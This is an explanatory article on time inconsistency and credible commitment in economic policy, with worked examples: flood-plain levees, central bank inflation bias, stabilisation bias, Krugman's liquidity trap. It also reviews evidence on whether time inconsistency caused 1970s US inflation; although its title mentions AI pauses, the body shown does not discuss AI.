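# Time inconsistency and credible commitment: rules, discretion and pledges to pause AI

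## What is time inconsistency?

A plan or promise is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce today but stops being the best one to follow once people have acted on the announcement, even though the policymaker still wants the same things and has learned nothing new. People who see this coming do not believe the announcement, and everyone can end up worse off than if the policymaker had been unable to change course. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gave the idea its modern form, and they later won a Nobel prize partly for that paper. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' official background to the prize, *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s back to the paper.

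Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, because protecting them costs more than the location is worth. Once houses are there, however, the government does better to build dams and levees than to let the houses flood. People know this, so they build there, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees.

In a hypothetical country, 1,000 households each choose between living on the plain and living on a nearby hill. A house on the plain is worth $30,000 more to its owner than a house on the hill. Without levees, each house on the plain will suffer $100,000 of flood damage over its life. Levees that prevent all the damage cost $60 million, which the government raises by taxing every household $60,000, wherever it lives.

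| What happens | Gain from location | Flood damage | Levee tax | Result per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays on the hill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone builds on the plain, no levees | +$30,000 | −$100,000 | 0 | −$70,000 |
| Everyone builds on the plain, levees follow | +$30,000 | 0 | −$60,000 | −$30,000 |

At the start, the government's best policy is to announce that it will never build levees. If households believe this, they all stay on the hill, because moving to the plain would lose them $70,000. But once the 1,000 houses are on the plain, the government can spend $60 million to prevent $100 million of damage, and a government that cares about its citizens will do it. A household that expects the levees, and expects its neighbours to move, will pay the tax whether or not it moves, so it moves to gain $30,000. Every household ends up $30,000 poorer than if the government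 had had no power to build levees.

Neighbours matter here because levees pay for themselves only once more than 600 houses stand on the plain. A lone settler would get no protection, so the plain could stay empty if every household expected the others to keep away. Kydland and Prescott's builder therefore asks what the government will do "if he and others build houses there". They also note a cruder solution, a law against building on the plain.

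The government's *optimal plan*, meaning the sequence of policies it would choose at the start if it could bind itself to all of them, is to build no levees whatever happens. It fails to carry out that plan because it has *discretion*: it chooses the best action afresh in each period, taking what people already expect as given. A *rule* is a policy that the government fixes in advance, though it may depend on events that everyone can observe ("no levees except around the hospital"). The government would keep to such a rule if it had *commitment*, an arrangement that makes departing from an announced policy impossible or leaves the government worse off for doing so. Barro (1984), in *Rules versus Discretion*, compares a commitment to a binding contract. Discretion is then a contract in which a person promises only to do whatever suits him best later on, and Barro remarks that such promises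 are easy to enforce. Passing a law does not always create commitment. The United States had a Gold Standard Act, but in 1933 it failed to protect people who held gold or had written contracts in gold.

*Credibility* is the degree to which others expect the policymaker to carry out an announced policy. People act on how likely they think the policy is. In the example, a household gains by moving to the plain if it thinks levees are more than 70% likely. Economists usually assume that people have *rational expectations*, meaning that they forecast policy without systematic error, using what they know of the policymaker's incentives. Kydland and Prescott's argument does not need people to predict policy perfectly, only to have some idea of how the government will respond to the situation it finds.

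Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, but people would put less effort into inventing if they expected this.

Few economists would recommend abolishing patents on these grounds. Economists ask instead how long a patent should last, which is a question about the best rule. Kydland and Prescott complained that economists reasoned sensibly about patents but advised governments to manage inflation and unemployment by doing whatever looked best at the time.

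### The two-period argument

The general argument needs only two periods. Write π₁ and π₂ for the government's policies in periods 1 and 2, and x₁ and x₂ for what people choose to do in each. Social welfare is S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂), a function that everyone agrees on and that never changes. People's choices depend on policy as follows:

x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂)

x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂)

The problem comes from the π₂ in the first line, which is there because people in period 1 act on the policy they expect in period 2. In the flood plain example, x₁ is the number of houses and π₂ is the levee.

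Now consider a policymaker who chooses π₂ when period 2 arrives. By then x₁ is history. A slightly higher π₂ changes welfare directly, and it also changes welfare by altering what people do in period 2. The policymaker keeps adjusting π₂ until these two effects cancel out:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0

(The symbol ∂S/∂π₂ stands for the change in S per unit of a very small rise in π₂, with everything else held still.) A planner who could choose π₂ at the start, and bind itself, would count one more effect, because a higher π₂ also changes x₁. Its condition is

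∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The factor ∂X₁/∂π₂ measures how much people change their choices in period 1 when they expect a slightly higher π₂. The term in square brackets measures how much a change in those choices affects social welfare, both directly and through its effect on choices in period 2.

Suppose the government can build its levee to any height. One more metre would cost $10 million and save the houses already standing $12 million of damage, so in period 2 it is worth $2 million more than it costs. In period 1, the government must also count the 100 extra houses that people will build on the plain if they expect the extra metre. Each of these houses costs society $30,000 more than it is worth to its owner, which adds $3 million of cost, so the metre now loses $1 million. Both calculations are correct. By period 2 the extra houses are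 there whether or not the government adds the metre, so it is right to leave them out.

The two conditions agree in two special cases. In the first, ∂X₁/∂π₂ is zero, so expected policy does not affect what people do beforehand, as in a town settled centuries before anyone could build a levee. In the second, the square bracket is zero, so society neither gains nor loses from a small change in people's earlier choices. This happens if builders must pay for their own levees. Nobody would pay $60,000 to gain $30,000, so households' own choices would also be best for the country.

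Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, states the same requirements in words. People's expectations of policy must affect their choices, and those choices must affect other people. She adds that the problem can arise even in a society of identical households with a perfectly benevolent government, which is why the result was so surprising. The households still have a conflict of interest, because each would like a house on the plain with everyone else helping to pay for the levee.

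Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if it is the best choice at each date, given what people have already done and that later policies will be chosen in the same way. The term can mislead, because "build levees wherever there are enough houses" is the consistent policy but also the worse one. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* calls a policy time consistent if a future policymaker lacks either the opportunity or the incentive to go back on it.

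Kydland and Prescott used a simulated tax credit for investment to test whether a government could escape this trap by learning from experience. In their model, the government picks the best policy assuming that firms will keep investing as before. Firms adapt to the new policy, economists re-estimate how firms behave, and the government chooses again. In one run, the first two rounds improved performance, but it then deteriorated, and the process settled on a policy clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. The loss was about as large as if the target variables had missed their targets by 10% on average. In another run, the process never settled, and the swings grew with each round. These were illustrations with chosen parameters, and Kydland and Prescott said their models were far from a tested theory. Still, whenever the process did settle, they could find a simple rule that beat the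 result, usually by a wide margin.

### What time inconsistency is not

It is tempting to blame the levees on a government that cannot see past the next election. Kydland and Prescott reject this: "The reason that such policies are suboptimal is not due to myopia." The policymaker in their model weighs all the future effects of its decision. On the flood plain a longer view makes things worse, if anything, since a government that counts a century of flood damage has more reason to build than one that counts a decade. What is missing is any way to make the later policymaker care about expectations that people formed earlier. (Patience can help when the same situation keeps recurring and people remember broken promises, but that requires more than two periods.)

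Economists often also use the term "time inconsistency" for a different problem, a change of preferences. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) studies a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over several years and reconsiders the plan as the years pass. The person gives less weight to later consumption, say 1 for this year, 0.6 for next year and 0.5 for the year after. In 1956 this person values consumption in 1957 at 1.2 times consumption in 1958. When 1957 arrives, the ratio is 1 to 0.6, or about 1.7, and the person spends more than planned. Strotz showed that this conflict disappears only if the weights shrink at a constant rate, as with 1, 0.6 and 0.36, where the ratio is about 1.7 in both years.

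Strotz's spender and the flood-plain government could both benefit from tying their own hands, which explains some of the confusion. But the spender comes to disagree with his earlier self about what is best, whereas the government still thinks, even after the levees are finished, that an empty plain would have been better. Chari (1988), in *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design*, attributes the difference to the number of decision makers. The government's problem arises because there is more than one, even though tastes stay fixed.

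A government is also not time inconsistent merely because it changes its mind when it learns something. If engineers discover that the river floods half as often as they thought, a new policy may be what the government would have wanted all along. The optimal plan can allow for this by specifying what to do under each possible finding. A useful test is whether the policymaker would have wanted to commit itself at the start to the action it is about to take, had it known then everything it knows now. It would have in the case of the revised flood risk, but not in the levee example, where every number was known on the first day. Tesfatsion (1986), in *Time Inconsistency of Benevolent Government Economies*, lists the unsurprising reasons why governments depart from their plans: unforeseen shocks, altered preferences, miscalculation, and goals that differ from those of the public. She then points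 to four studies in which governments depart from their plans even though none of these is present.

Time inconsistency is also different from incompetence. Kydland and Prescott say that the case against discretion does not rest on policymakers being "stupid or evil", and the government they model makes no errors. Real governments do make errors, and Stokey suspects that many of the biggest policy blunders come from incompetence or pressure from special interests and have little to do with time inconsistency. A bad outcome, or even a broken promise, is therefore weak evidence of time inconsistency until someone shows that the policymaker had a good reason to break its word.

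### How the case for rules changed

Economists had argued for rules long before 1977, mostly because they thought policymakers knew too little. Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, proposed that the government set its spending programmes and tax rates without regard to booms and slumps, create money to cover any deficit, and withdraw money from circulation when it had a surplus. In a slump, tax receipts fall and payments to the unemployed rise, so the budget would counter the slump without any new policy decision.

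Friedman distrusted discretionary policy mainly because it takes effect late. Officials need time to notice a slump and to act, and their action then takes time to work. By then a recovery may be under way, and the stimulus adds to the next boom. Friedman also had political objections to discretion, but he openly admitted that his economic case rested on ignorance of what causes fluctuations, and that someone who understood the causes much better than he did might not think his scheme the best.

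The obvious reply to this was to find better officials. As Barro describes the older debate, there seemed to be no defence for binding a policymaker who was both intelligent and well-meaning. Kydland and Prescott supplied one. The government in the flood plain example knows everything and wants only what is good for its citizens, and it would still be better off bound. Better economics would not help it, and a public that understood the government better would make things worse, because households that had not worked out what the government would do might have stayed on the hill.

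Kydland and Prescott still relied on the older argument in their conclusions, advising that steady money growth and constant tax rates were safer until economists had a tested theory of fluctuations. Friedman had by then reached a similar position, replacing his 1948 scheme with a rule based on money growth, a shift that Lothian and Tavlas (2016) attribute to his joint work with Anna Schwartz. Stokey also thinks the older argument is worth reviving, because a rule that is hard to change offers some protection when a misguided or greedy government takes office.

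But a policymaker who follows a rule to overcome time inconsistency will want to break it as soon as people believe in it, and Barro points out that breaking it may look good to everyone at the time. Friedman's argument did not have this difficulty, because a policymaker who follows a rule out of distrust for its own forecasts has no particular wish to break it. The new argument therefore requires some way to keep the policymaker to the rule. Kydland and Prescott suggested keeping rules simple, so that any departure would be obvious, and having Congress pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years.

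## Why does discretion raise inflation without lowering unemployment?

A central bank can sometimes lower unemployment by raising inflation, but only if the inflation takes people by surprise. Suppose workers and firms agree on wages in January, when everybody expects prices to rise by 2% over the year. If the central bank lets prices rise by 4%, firms sell their goods for more than they planned while wages stay the same, so they hire more people. If everybody had expected 4%, workers would have asked for 2% more in January, and firms would have had no reason to hire more people.

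Economists call this relationship the *expectations-augmented Phillips curve*:

unemployment = natural rate − α × (inflation − expected inflation)

The *natural rate* is the unemployment rate when inflation turns out as people expected. It may be higher than anyone would like. Each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by α points. Kydland and Prescott used this curve for their main example, in which a central bank with discretion produces too much inflation without lowering unemployment.

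### One economy in numbers

Take a country with a natural rate of 5% and an α of 1:

unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation)

The central bank, like everyone else in the country, would prefer zero inflation and 3% unemployment. It measures how far it has fallen short by

loss = inflation² + (unemployment − 3)²

Because the misses are squared, big ones count for much more than small ones. Each year people form their expectations and set wages, and then the central bank chooses the inflation rate.

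Suppose the bank announces zero inflation and people believe it. If the bank keeps its word, unemployment is 5% and the loss is 0 + 4 = 4. If it creates 1% inflation instead, unemployment drops to 4% and the loss is 1 + 1 = 2. At 2% inflation, unemployment would reach the target of 3%, but the loss would be 4 again. So the bank minimizes its loss by choosing 1% inflation.

But people who know what the bank wants will not keep expecting zero inflation. If they expect 1%, the bank's best choice is 1.5%. In general, the bank's best choice is 1% plus half the rate people expect.

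| Expected inflation | Bank's best choice | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 4% | 2 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 1.5% | 1.75% | 4.75% | 6.1 |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 8 |
| 3% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 12.5 |

The bank does what people expect only when they expect 2% inflation. It could still surprise them, but it no longer wants to, because raising inflation to 3% would bring unemployment down to 4%, for a loss of 10. When inflation is zero, a small increase does almost no harm, so the bank chooses to allow it. By 2%, the harm from a little more inflation has grown until it just cancels the gain from a little less unemployment.

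If people expected last year's inflation to continue, a bank that considered only the current year would move down the first four rows of the table, and unemployment would fall by less each year. Kydland and Prescott thought people were smarter than this, and argued that expectations change as soon as a new government with different priorities takes office. With rational expectations, people work out where the process ends and expect 2% inflation from the start, so the bank never gets even one year of lower unemployment.

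A bank that could bind itself to zero inflation would have a loss of 4. With discretion its loss is 8, because unemployment is still 5% and inflation is now 2%. Those two points are the *inflation bias*, the additional average inflation that discretion produces with no gain in employment.

The bank would do better still, with a loss of 2, if people believed its promise of zero inflation and it then chose 1%. The gain from breaking a promise that people believe, here 4 − 2 = 2, is called the *temptation*. The bank never gets this gain, because people know it would choose 1% and so do not believe the promise.

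If the bank ignores the temptation and delivers zero inflation when people expect 2%, unemployment rises to 7% and the loss is 16. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, compare advising such a bank to keep prices stable with advising firms to produce more from the same inputs. They also argue that the bank faces a hard choice even though unemployment equals its natural rate on average, because once people have set their expectations, the bank can choose between more inflation and more unemployment.

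If the public expected prices to fall by 2%, the bank would choose zero inflation, unemployment would be 3%, and the loss would be zero. But no single worker or firm has any reason to forecast −2% for the common good when inflation will actually be zero. Fischer (1988), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, brings up this apparent solution as a tempting mistake.

### What makes the bias larger

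Barro and Gordon call their theory "positive" because it is meant to explain what policymakers do, whereas a normative theory would recommend what they should do. They allow the two parts of the loss to carry different weights, a for unemployment and b for inflation, and they suppose that the bank aims for some fraction k of the natural rate. Inflation under discretion is then

inflation = (aα/b) × (1 − k) × natural rate

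In the example, a, b and α are all 1, and k is 0.6 because the unemployment target is 3% and the natural rate is 5%. Inflation is therefore (1 − 0.6) × 5 = 2%.

If the natural rate rises from 5% to 7%, inflation rises from 2% to 2.8%, because the bank raises its unemployment target only from 3% to 4.2% and so has a wider gap to close. Barro and Gordon concede that their assumption that the target rises by less than the natural rate is harder to justify than the rest. If the bank raised its target by the full two points, the gap would stay at two points and inflation would stay at 2%.

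The formula also explains why a rational central bank might keep fighting unemployment to no effect. The natural rate of unemployment rises in bad times and falls slowly, so a bank with discretion creates more inflation when unemployment is high. People expect the extra inflation, so it does not raise employment. The bank continues because, given what people expect, stopping would make unemployment worse.

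Inflation is also higher if people mind it less. Suppose the country halves the harm from inflation, so that b falls to 0.5. The bank now chooses 4% inflation, and the loss rises from 8 to 0.5 × 16 + 4 = 12, so the country is worse off even though any given rate of inflation does less harm. If the bank did not mind inflation at all, it would choose a higher rate than people expected, whatever they expected, and the model would have no solution.

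A stronger effect of surprise inflation on unemployment has a similar result. Fischer works with output instead of unemployment, but in the notation used here his result is that the losses from cheating, from the zero-inflation rule and from discretion always stand in the ratio

1/(1 + θ) : 1 : 1 + θ, where θ = aα²/b

In the example θ is 1, which gives losses of 2, 4 and 8. If one point of surprise inflation removed two points of unemployment, θ would be 4 and the losses would be 0.8, 4 and 20. The bank would have more to gain by fooling people, but they would expect it to try, so it would end up much worse off.

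The same argument applies to other things a government can gain from surprise inflation, such as relief from debt. Suppose a government has borrowed $1 trillion at fixed interest rates. An unexpected 2% rise in prices cuts the real value of its debt by about $20 billion without discouraging anyone from working or investing, because the loans have already been made. Lenders know this and ask for higher interest rates from the start. In Barro and Gordon's theory, inflation settles where the harm from a little more of it outweighs what the government could save by surprising its lenders, so a government with a larger debt has higher inflation. Wars raise inflation for a similar reason, because the government needs more money and other taxes do more damage.

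Linking the debt to the price level would remove this motive, but it might not lower inflation, because it could also make inflation less harmful and so increase the inflation bias. There is also some reason to doubt that governments are this opportunistic. Fischer remarks that governments always have an incentive to tax private wealth and the national debt by surprise, yet they rarely do so openly.

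This all depends on the central bank wanting unemployment below its natural rate, an assumption Fischer calls crucial. If the bank in the example aimed for 5%, it would have no reason to surprise people with inflation, so they would expect zero inflation and get it.

The usual reason given for aiming below the natural rate of unemployment is that taxes and unemployment benefits make that rate too high. Someone who takes a job pays taxes and stops drawing benefits, which helps the rest of the country, but the worker doesn't count that gain when deciding whether to take the job. Too few people work as a result, so even a benevolent central bank would want employment to be higher. In the flood-plain example, sharing the cost of levees created a similar gap between private and public interests. A less flattering possibility is that the government cares more about employment than the public does.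 Economists disagree about whether real central banks aim for unemployment below the natural rate.

### A bank that aims for nothing unusual

It would be convenient if a bank could avoid time inconsistency by setting itself a realistic target. Clarida, Galí and Gertler (1999), in *The Science of Monetary Policy*, show that it can't. Their model has a different Phillips curve, in which firms set prices that will stay in place for some time and therefore think about where other prices are going:

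inflation = λ × output gap + β × inflation expected next period + cost shock

The *output gap* is the difference between what the country produces and what it would produce if all wages and prices adjusted at once. A negative gap means a slump. The cost shock is anything that pushes prices up without extra demand, such as a jump in the price of oil. The bank wants inflation on target and a gap of zero, so it isn't trying to push output above the level it would reach if wages and prices adjusted at once.

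A two-year example shows how the problem arises. Let λ and β both be 1, and measure inflation as the distance from its target. A cost shock of 5 arrives in year 1 and is gone by year 2, and everyone expects inflation to be on target from year 3. Each year's loss is inflation² + gap².

A bank with discretion has no reason to cause a slump in year 2, when the shock is over, so it will set both inflation and the gap to zero. Firms know this in year 1, so inflation that year is the gap plus 5. The bank minimizes its loss, at 12.5, by choosing a gap of −2.5, which leaves inflation at 2.5.

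Now suppose the bank can commit to a mild slump in year 2, with a gap of −1 and inflation of −1. Firms that expect their competitors to charge less next year raise their own prices by less this year, so inflation in year 1 is now the gap plus 4. The bank chooses a gap of −2 and gets inflation of 2. The loss is 8 in year 1 and 2 in year 2, for a total of 10.

By year 2, the promise of a slump has already had its effect on firms. Cancelling the slump would then reduce the bank's loss by 2 and harm nobody, so a bank that can cancel it will. Firms foresee this and don't believe the promise, so the bank's loss returns to 12.5.

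Economists call this problem *stabilisation bias*. The bank has to respond too strongly in the year of the shock because it cannot convince people that it will keep responding afterwards. This does not make inflation too high on average, since a cost shock of −5 would produce the same mistake in the other direction.

The gain from commitment can be large when shocks last. In Clarida and colleagues' model, if half of each shock carries over into the next period, a central bank that commits to a simple rule reduces inflation about twice as much for each point of lost output as a bank with discretion. An even better plan is to keep pushing output down for as long as inflation is above target, even as the shock fades, but the bank will want to drop this plan halfway through.

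These results come from a model, and the two-year example uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Clarida and colleagues called economists' understanding of what commitment means for practical policy "relatively primitive". But in their argument, even central bankers who never aim for an unemployment rate they cannot sustain would want to promise more than they would later like to deliver. This answers an obvious objection to the inflation bias, that sensible central bankers would not aim for such a rate.

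### When the bank must promise inflation

In a deep slump, a central bank can have the reverse problem and need people to expect *more* inflation than it will later want to create.

Spending depends on the real interest rate, which is roughly the ordinary interest rate minus expected inflation. A central bank fights a slump by lowering the real rate. But it cannot push the ordinary rate much below zero, because people would rather hold cash than lend at a loss. If the country needs a real rate of −2% to keep everyone employed, and people expect no inflation, the bank cannot cut the ordinary rate far enough. Economists call this a *liquidity trap*.

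Japan was in this position when Krugman wrote *It's Baaack* (1998). Its economy had been stagnant since 1991, short-term interest rates were below 1%, and the Bank of Japan said that it could do no more. Krugman found this puzzling, because almost all economists agree that printing enough money raises prices. He argued that it does so only if people expect the extra money to stay in circulation. If they expect the bank to withdraw the money as soon as prices start to rise, printing it has no effect, because the bank is just swapping one asset that pays no interest for another.

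In Krugman's simplest model, prices adjust freely and people expect the central bank to hold next year's price level at, say, 100. If the interest rate is zero and the real rate has to be −2%, prices must rise by about 2% over the year. Since next year's level is fixed at 100, today's must fall to about 98, however much money the bank prints today. In a real economy, wages and prices do not fall that easily, so unemployment rises instead. To keep today's prices at 100, the bank has to convince people that next year's will be about 102.

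Krugman advised the bank to "credibly promise to be irresponsible". This is difficult because people believe the bank is responsible and expect it, probably rightly, to go back to stable prices as soon as the slump is over.

The losses can be worked out as before. Suppose the natural rate of unemployment is 5% and the bank aims for exactly that. Each point by which the real interest rate is too high adds one point of unemployment this year. Next year the slump will be over, and any inflation then will be pure cost. The total loss is

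(this year's unemployment − 5)² + (next year's inflation)²

If people expect no inflation next year, the real rate is two points too high, unemployment is 7%, and the loss is 4. A bank that could bind itself would choose 1% inflation next year. Unemployment would then be 6%, and the loss would be 2, with 1 from unemployment and 1 from inflation. But when next year comes, the bank can cut the total loss to 1 by choosing zero inflation instead. People foresee this and expect zero inflation, so the loss is still 4.

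Eggertsson and Woodford (2003), in *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy*, reach a similar conclusion in a fuller model. They find that even unconventional asset purchases do nothing if people expect the bank to choose its future policy only by looking ahead, as a bank with discretion does. They also find that a credible commitment to let future policy depend on the past, by keeping it looser after a slump than it otherwise would be, can undo most of the damage done by the floor on interest rates.

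Krugman (2021) recalls in *Its baaack* that after the global financial crisis the whole advanced world, not just Japan, went through a long period of near-zero interest rates.

This does not explain how a central bank can make people expect inflation that it will not want later. Eggertsson and Woodford suggest in the working-paper version, *Optimal Monetary Policy in a Liquidity Trap* (2003), that some actions with no direct effect on the economy may still help by making the bank's commitment more believable. By Barro and Gordon's reasoning, a large government debt should also help, because it gives the government a reason to want the inflation when the time comes.

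## Did time inconsistency cause the inflation of the 1970s?

Consumer prices in the United States rose by a little over 1% a year in the early 1960s and by more than 13% in 1980. By 1983 inflation had fallen to about 3%. A possible explanation, based on Barro and Gordon's model, is that the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, had discretion, and the inflation bias rose and later fell with the natural rate of unemployment.

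Ireland (1998), in *Does the Time-Consistency Problem Explain the Behavior of Inflation in the United States?*, tested this explanation on quarterly data from 1960 to 1997. In his version of the model, changes in the natural rate are partly permanent, so unemployment and inflation both drift without returning to a fixed average. Because both follow the natural rate, they should be *cointegrated*, meaning that some fixed combination of them (here, inflation minus a multiple of unemployment) keeps returning to the same level.

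Ireland found that the two series did drift together. He rejected the hypothesis of no cointegration at the 5% level in one test and at the 1% level in another.

The model did much worse at explaining movements from one quarter to the next. It implies that inflation differs from a fixed multiple of unemployment only by random noise, but in the data almost 90% of any difference carried over into the following quarter. Ireland got a test statistic of 275, when about 30 would have been enough to reject the model's short-run restrictions at the 0.1% level. He thought it unreasonable to expect three simple equations to capture every movement in the data, and concluded that time inconsistency may explain the long rise and fall in inflation.

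The size of the effect is a bigger problem. In Ireland's estimates, each extra point of unemployment goes with about 0.17 points more inflation per quarter, or 0.7 points per year. The economist Robert Gordon (not Barro's co-author) estimated in 1981 that the natural rate had risen from 4.7% in the mid-1960s to 5.4% in the mid-1970s. At Ireland's rate, that would have added half a point to annual inflation. Even a rise of three points would have added only about two. Two series can be cointegrated, and so move together, even when one has far too small an effect to explain the other.

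Inflation also rose and fell in many other rich countries over the same decades. *Testing Commitment Models of Monetary Policy* applied Peter Ireland's approach to members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found that the model fitted only the United States. The model therefore can't explain the trend these countries shared.

### Openness to trade

*Openness and Inflation* (Romer, 1993) compared inflation across countries. When a central bank surprises people with extra money, the currency loses value and imports become more expensive. This does more harm in a country that trades a lot, so its central bank has less to gain from a surprise. If discretion causes inflation, countries that are more open to trade should have less of it. Romer found a strong negative relationship between openness and average inflation.

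This is a better test in one respect, because the temptation differs between countries for a reason that has little to do with their inflation history. Later researchers disputed the result, though Lin, Mei and colleagues (2017), in *Romer was right on openness and inflation*, found support for it in Sub-Saharan Africa. Wynne and Kersting (2007), in *Openness and Inflation*, accept the relationship but doubt the usual explanation, because it requires surprise inflation to raise employment less in open economies, which does not seem to match the facts.

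Romer's finding also does little to explain the inflation of the 1970s. The United States became more open to trade during that decade, which, according to that finding, should have lowered its inflation.

### Did the Fed want unemployment below the natural rate?

Alan Blinder, an economist and former Fed governor, argued in 1997 that this whole literature was largely irrelevant to the central banking of his day. Officials who understand that they cannot keep unemployment below its natural rate, he reasoned, will not try to. If so, the inflation bias disappears. (It can survive in a weaker form. Alex Cukierman showed that a bank aiming for exactly the natural rate still produces too much inflation if it is unsure about the economy and minds high unemployment more than low.)

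Blinder served at the Fed in the 1990s, so his experience is weak evidence about the 1970s. In *Did Time Inconsistency Contribute to the Great Inflation?*, Chappell and McGregor (2003) examined the 1970–1978 records of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the Fed's interest rate. In February 1974, Governor Jeffrey Bucher doubted that Congress would accept 5% unemployment and was certain that it would not accept 6%. In July 1977, after a staff economist explained that changes in the labour force had pushed unemployment up, Governor Charles Partee asked whether 6¼% might now be a pretty good rate. He added that he had heard nothing in Washington to suggest that anyone would accept it. These officials felt pressure to aim below what they took to be the natural rate, whatever they privately thought was possible.

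The economic historian Bradford DeLong found no sign of time inconsistency in the Fed's deliberations. Nobody seemed to worry that the public would disbelieve a promise of low inflation, or that later officials would break one. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini replied that critics of this kind miss the point. They argued that once people expect inflation, a central bank with discretion keeps it going because stopping would cause a recession, not because the bank is trying to fool anyone.

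The records fit this description fairly well. In 1978 Partee spoke of a "built-in inflation rate" that came from labour contracts already signed. In August 1975 the committee discussed whether to create more money to accommodate higher food and energy prices. Arthur Burns, the Fed's chairman, warned that always doing so would mean endless inflation. The committee then left its interest rate unchanged, which Chappell and McGregor count as accommodating the higher prices once more.

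Chappell and McGregor admit that they had to be selective and that reading transcripts cannot test one theory against another. They gathered these passages while reading the records for a different purpose, so deliberate cherry-picking is less likely, but the selection could still be biased.

The economist Bennett McCallum objected to the theory itself. He argued that once a central bank understands that trying to exploit people's expectations will only produce inflation, it can choose not to do it, without a contract or law to bind it.

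But once people believe such a bank, it is tempted to surprise them with a little inflation. A bank that always resists already has the commitment that, according to the theory, is missing, and McCallum's argument doesn't explain where the bank got it. Nor does it explain why people would believe in that commitment beforehand, and until they do, zero inflation means high unemployment. Lawrence Roos, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, described the difficulty in January 1978 by comparing the committee to an alcoholic who takes "a little drink this time" and always means to do something about it later.

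However, McCallum's view has some historical support. Paul Volcker, who became Fed chairman in 1979, brought inflation down within a few years although the Fed's basic institutions had not changed. Either he found the resolve McCallum had in mind, or the temptation to inflate had shrunk. Chappell and McGregor lean towards the second explanation, because the president at first seemed more averse to inflation and the natural rate of unemployment had begun to fall.

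### Mistakes about the economy

A central bank can also produce inflation by accident. Orphanides (2000), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, asked what interest rates the Fed would have set in the 1970s if it had followed the Taylor rule, a formula from 1993 that many economists regard as good policy. The rule sets the interest rate at

2 + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap

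Orphanides used the unrevised figures available at the time and got interest rates not very different from the Fed's actual rates.

Suppose inflation is 6% and the economy is running at full capacity. The rule gives an interest rate of 10%. If officials wrongly believe that output is 6% below capacity, the rule gives 7%, and the real interest rate is 1% instead of 4%. Officials then raise inflation while believing they are reducing it. A binding rule would not have helped, because officials would have put the same wrong estimate of output into it. On this account, the 1970s support Friedman's older argument that policymakers know too little more than they support Kydland and Prescott's argument about time inconsistency.

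Chappell and McGregor answer that if the Fed had merely misjudged the economy, it should have noticed and changed course after a few years of rising prices. The records also show that its policymakers knew they were risking more inflation. This is a reasonable objection if officials made only one mistake, but they may have made two that made each other harder to notice. *Why Inflation Rose and Fell* presents a model in which high inflation lasts a long time when policymakers underestimate both the natural rate of unemployment and the persistence of inflation. Because they expect inflation to fade, they see no need to act for some time. The estimated model closely matches postwar inflation and unemployment in the United States.

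Sargent and Söderström (2000), in *The conquest of American inflation*, consider a different mistake. In 1960, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow found that American inflation had tended to be higher when unemployment was low, and suggested that the government could lower unemployment by choosing higher inflation. Policymakers took the advice and inflation rose, but unemployment did not stay down.

Sargent and Söderström compare two accounts of what happened next. In the popular one, economists worked out that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment was temporary, policymakers eventually listened, and inflation came down. One difficulty is that knowing the right theory doesn't remove the temptation to inflate.

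In the account they prefer, the Fed never learns the right theory. It keeps re-estimating the trade-off from recent data and choosing the inflation rate that looks best. As people come to expect inflation, the trade-off in the data gets worse, until low inflation looks best to the Fed. The Fed reaches this point only if it gives more weight to recent years. If it weighted all years equally, it could settle on a mistaken belief that its own policy kept confirming, with inflation no lower than under ordinary discretion.

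The Fed was slow to act even after economists had good evidence that the trade-off was temporary. Cogley and Sargent (2004), in *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation*, attribute the delay to uncertainty about which of three models of the economy was right. A central bank that is 90% sure it can safely reduce inflation may still hold back if it sees a 10% chance of disaster.

Political pressure on the Fed partly supports the time-inconsistency explanation and partly counts against it. In Barro and Gordon's formula, a president who pushes the Fed towards lower unemployment, as Richard Nixon did with Burns, widens the gap that produces the inflation bias. But if the president wants lower unemployment only until the next election, his goals differ from the public's, and the public would have reason to object even if surprise inflation worked. Sargent mentions another reading of Burns, by Chari, Christiano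 and Eichenbaum. They quote Burns at length to argue that he understood the natural rate but felt caught in an "expectations trap", with no good way to stop inflation that everyone expected.

### How often did the Fed keep to its plans?

Economists usually assume that a central bank either always keeps its promises or never does. *How Credible Is the Federal Reserve?* (Debortoli and Lakdawala, 2016) estimates how often the Fed kept its promises between 1966 and 2012. In the model, the Fed has a fixed probability each quarter of continuing with its earlier plan. Otherwise it makes the best new plan it can. People know this probability and take it into account.

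The Fed had an estimated 81% chance of keeping its plan from one quarter to the next, with a likely range of 78% to 85%. It therefore made a new plan about every five quarters, and any given plan had a 43% chance of lasting a year. The changes of plan can be dated only when the old and new plans would have led to clearly different results. The most likely dates include the end of 1969 (just before Burns took over), the second half of 1980 (under Volcker) and the end of 2008.

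Debortoli and Lakdawala calculate that moving from full discretion to full commitment would be as valuable as permanently lowering inflation by 1.2 percentage points. The Fed, which kept its promises 81% of the time, secured only about a tenth of that gain.

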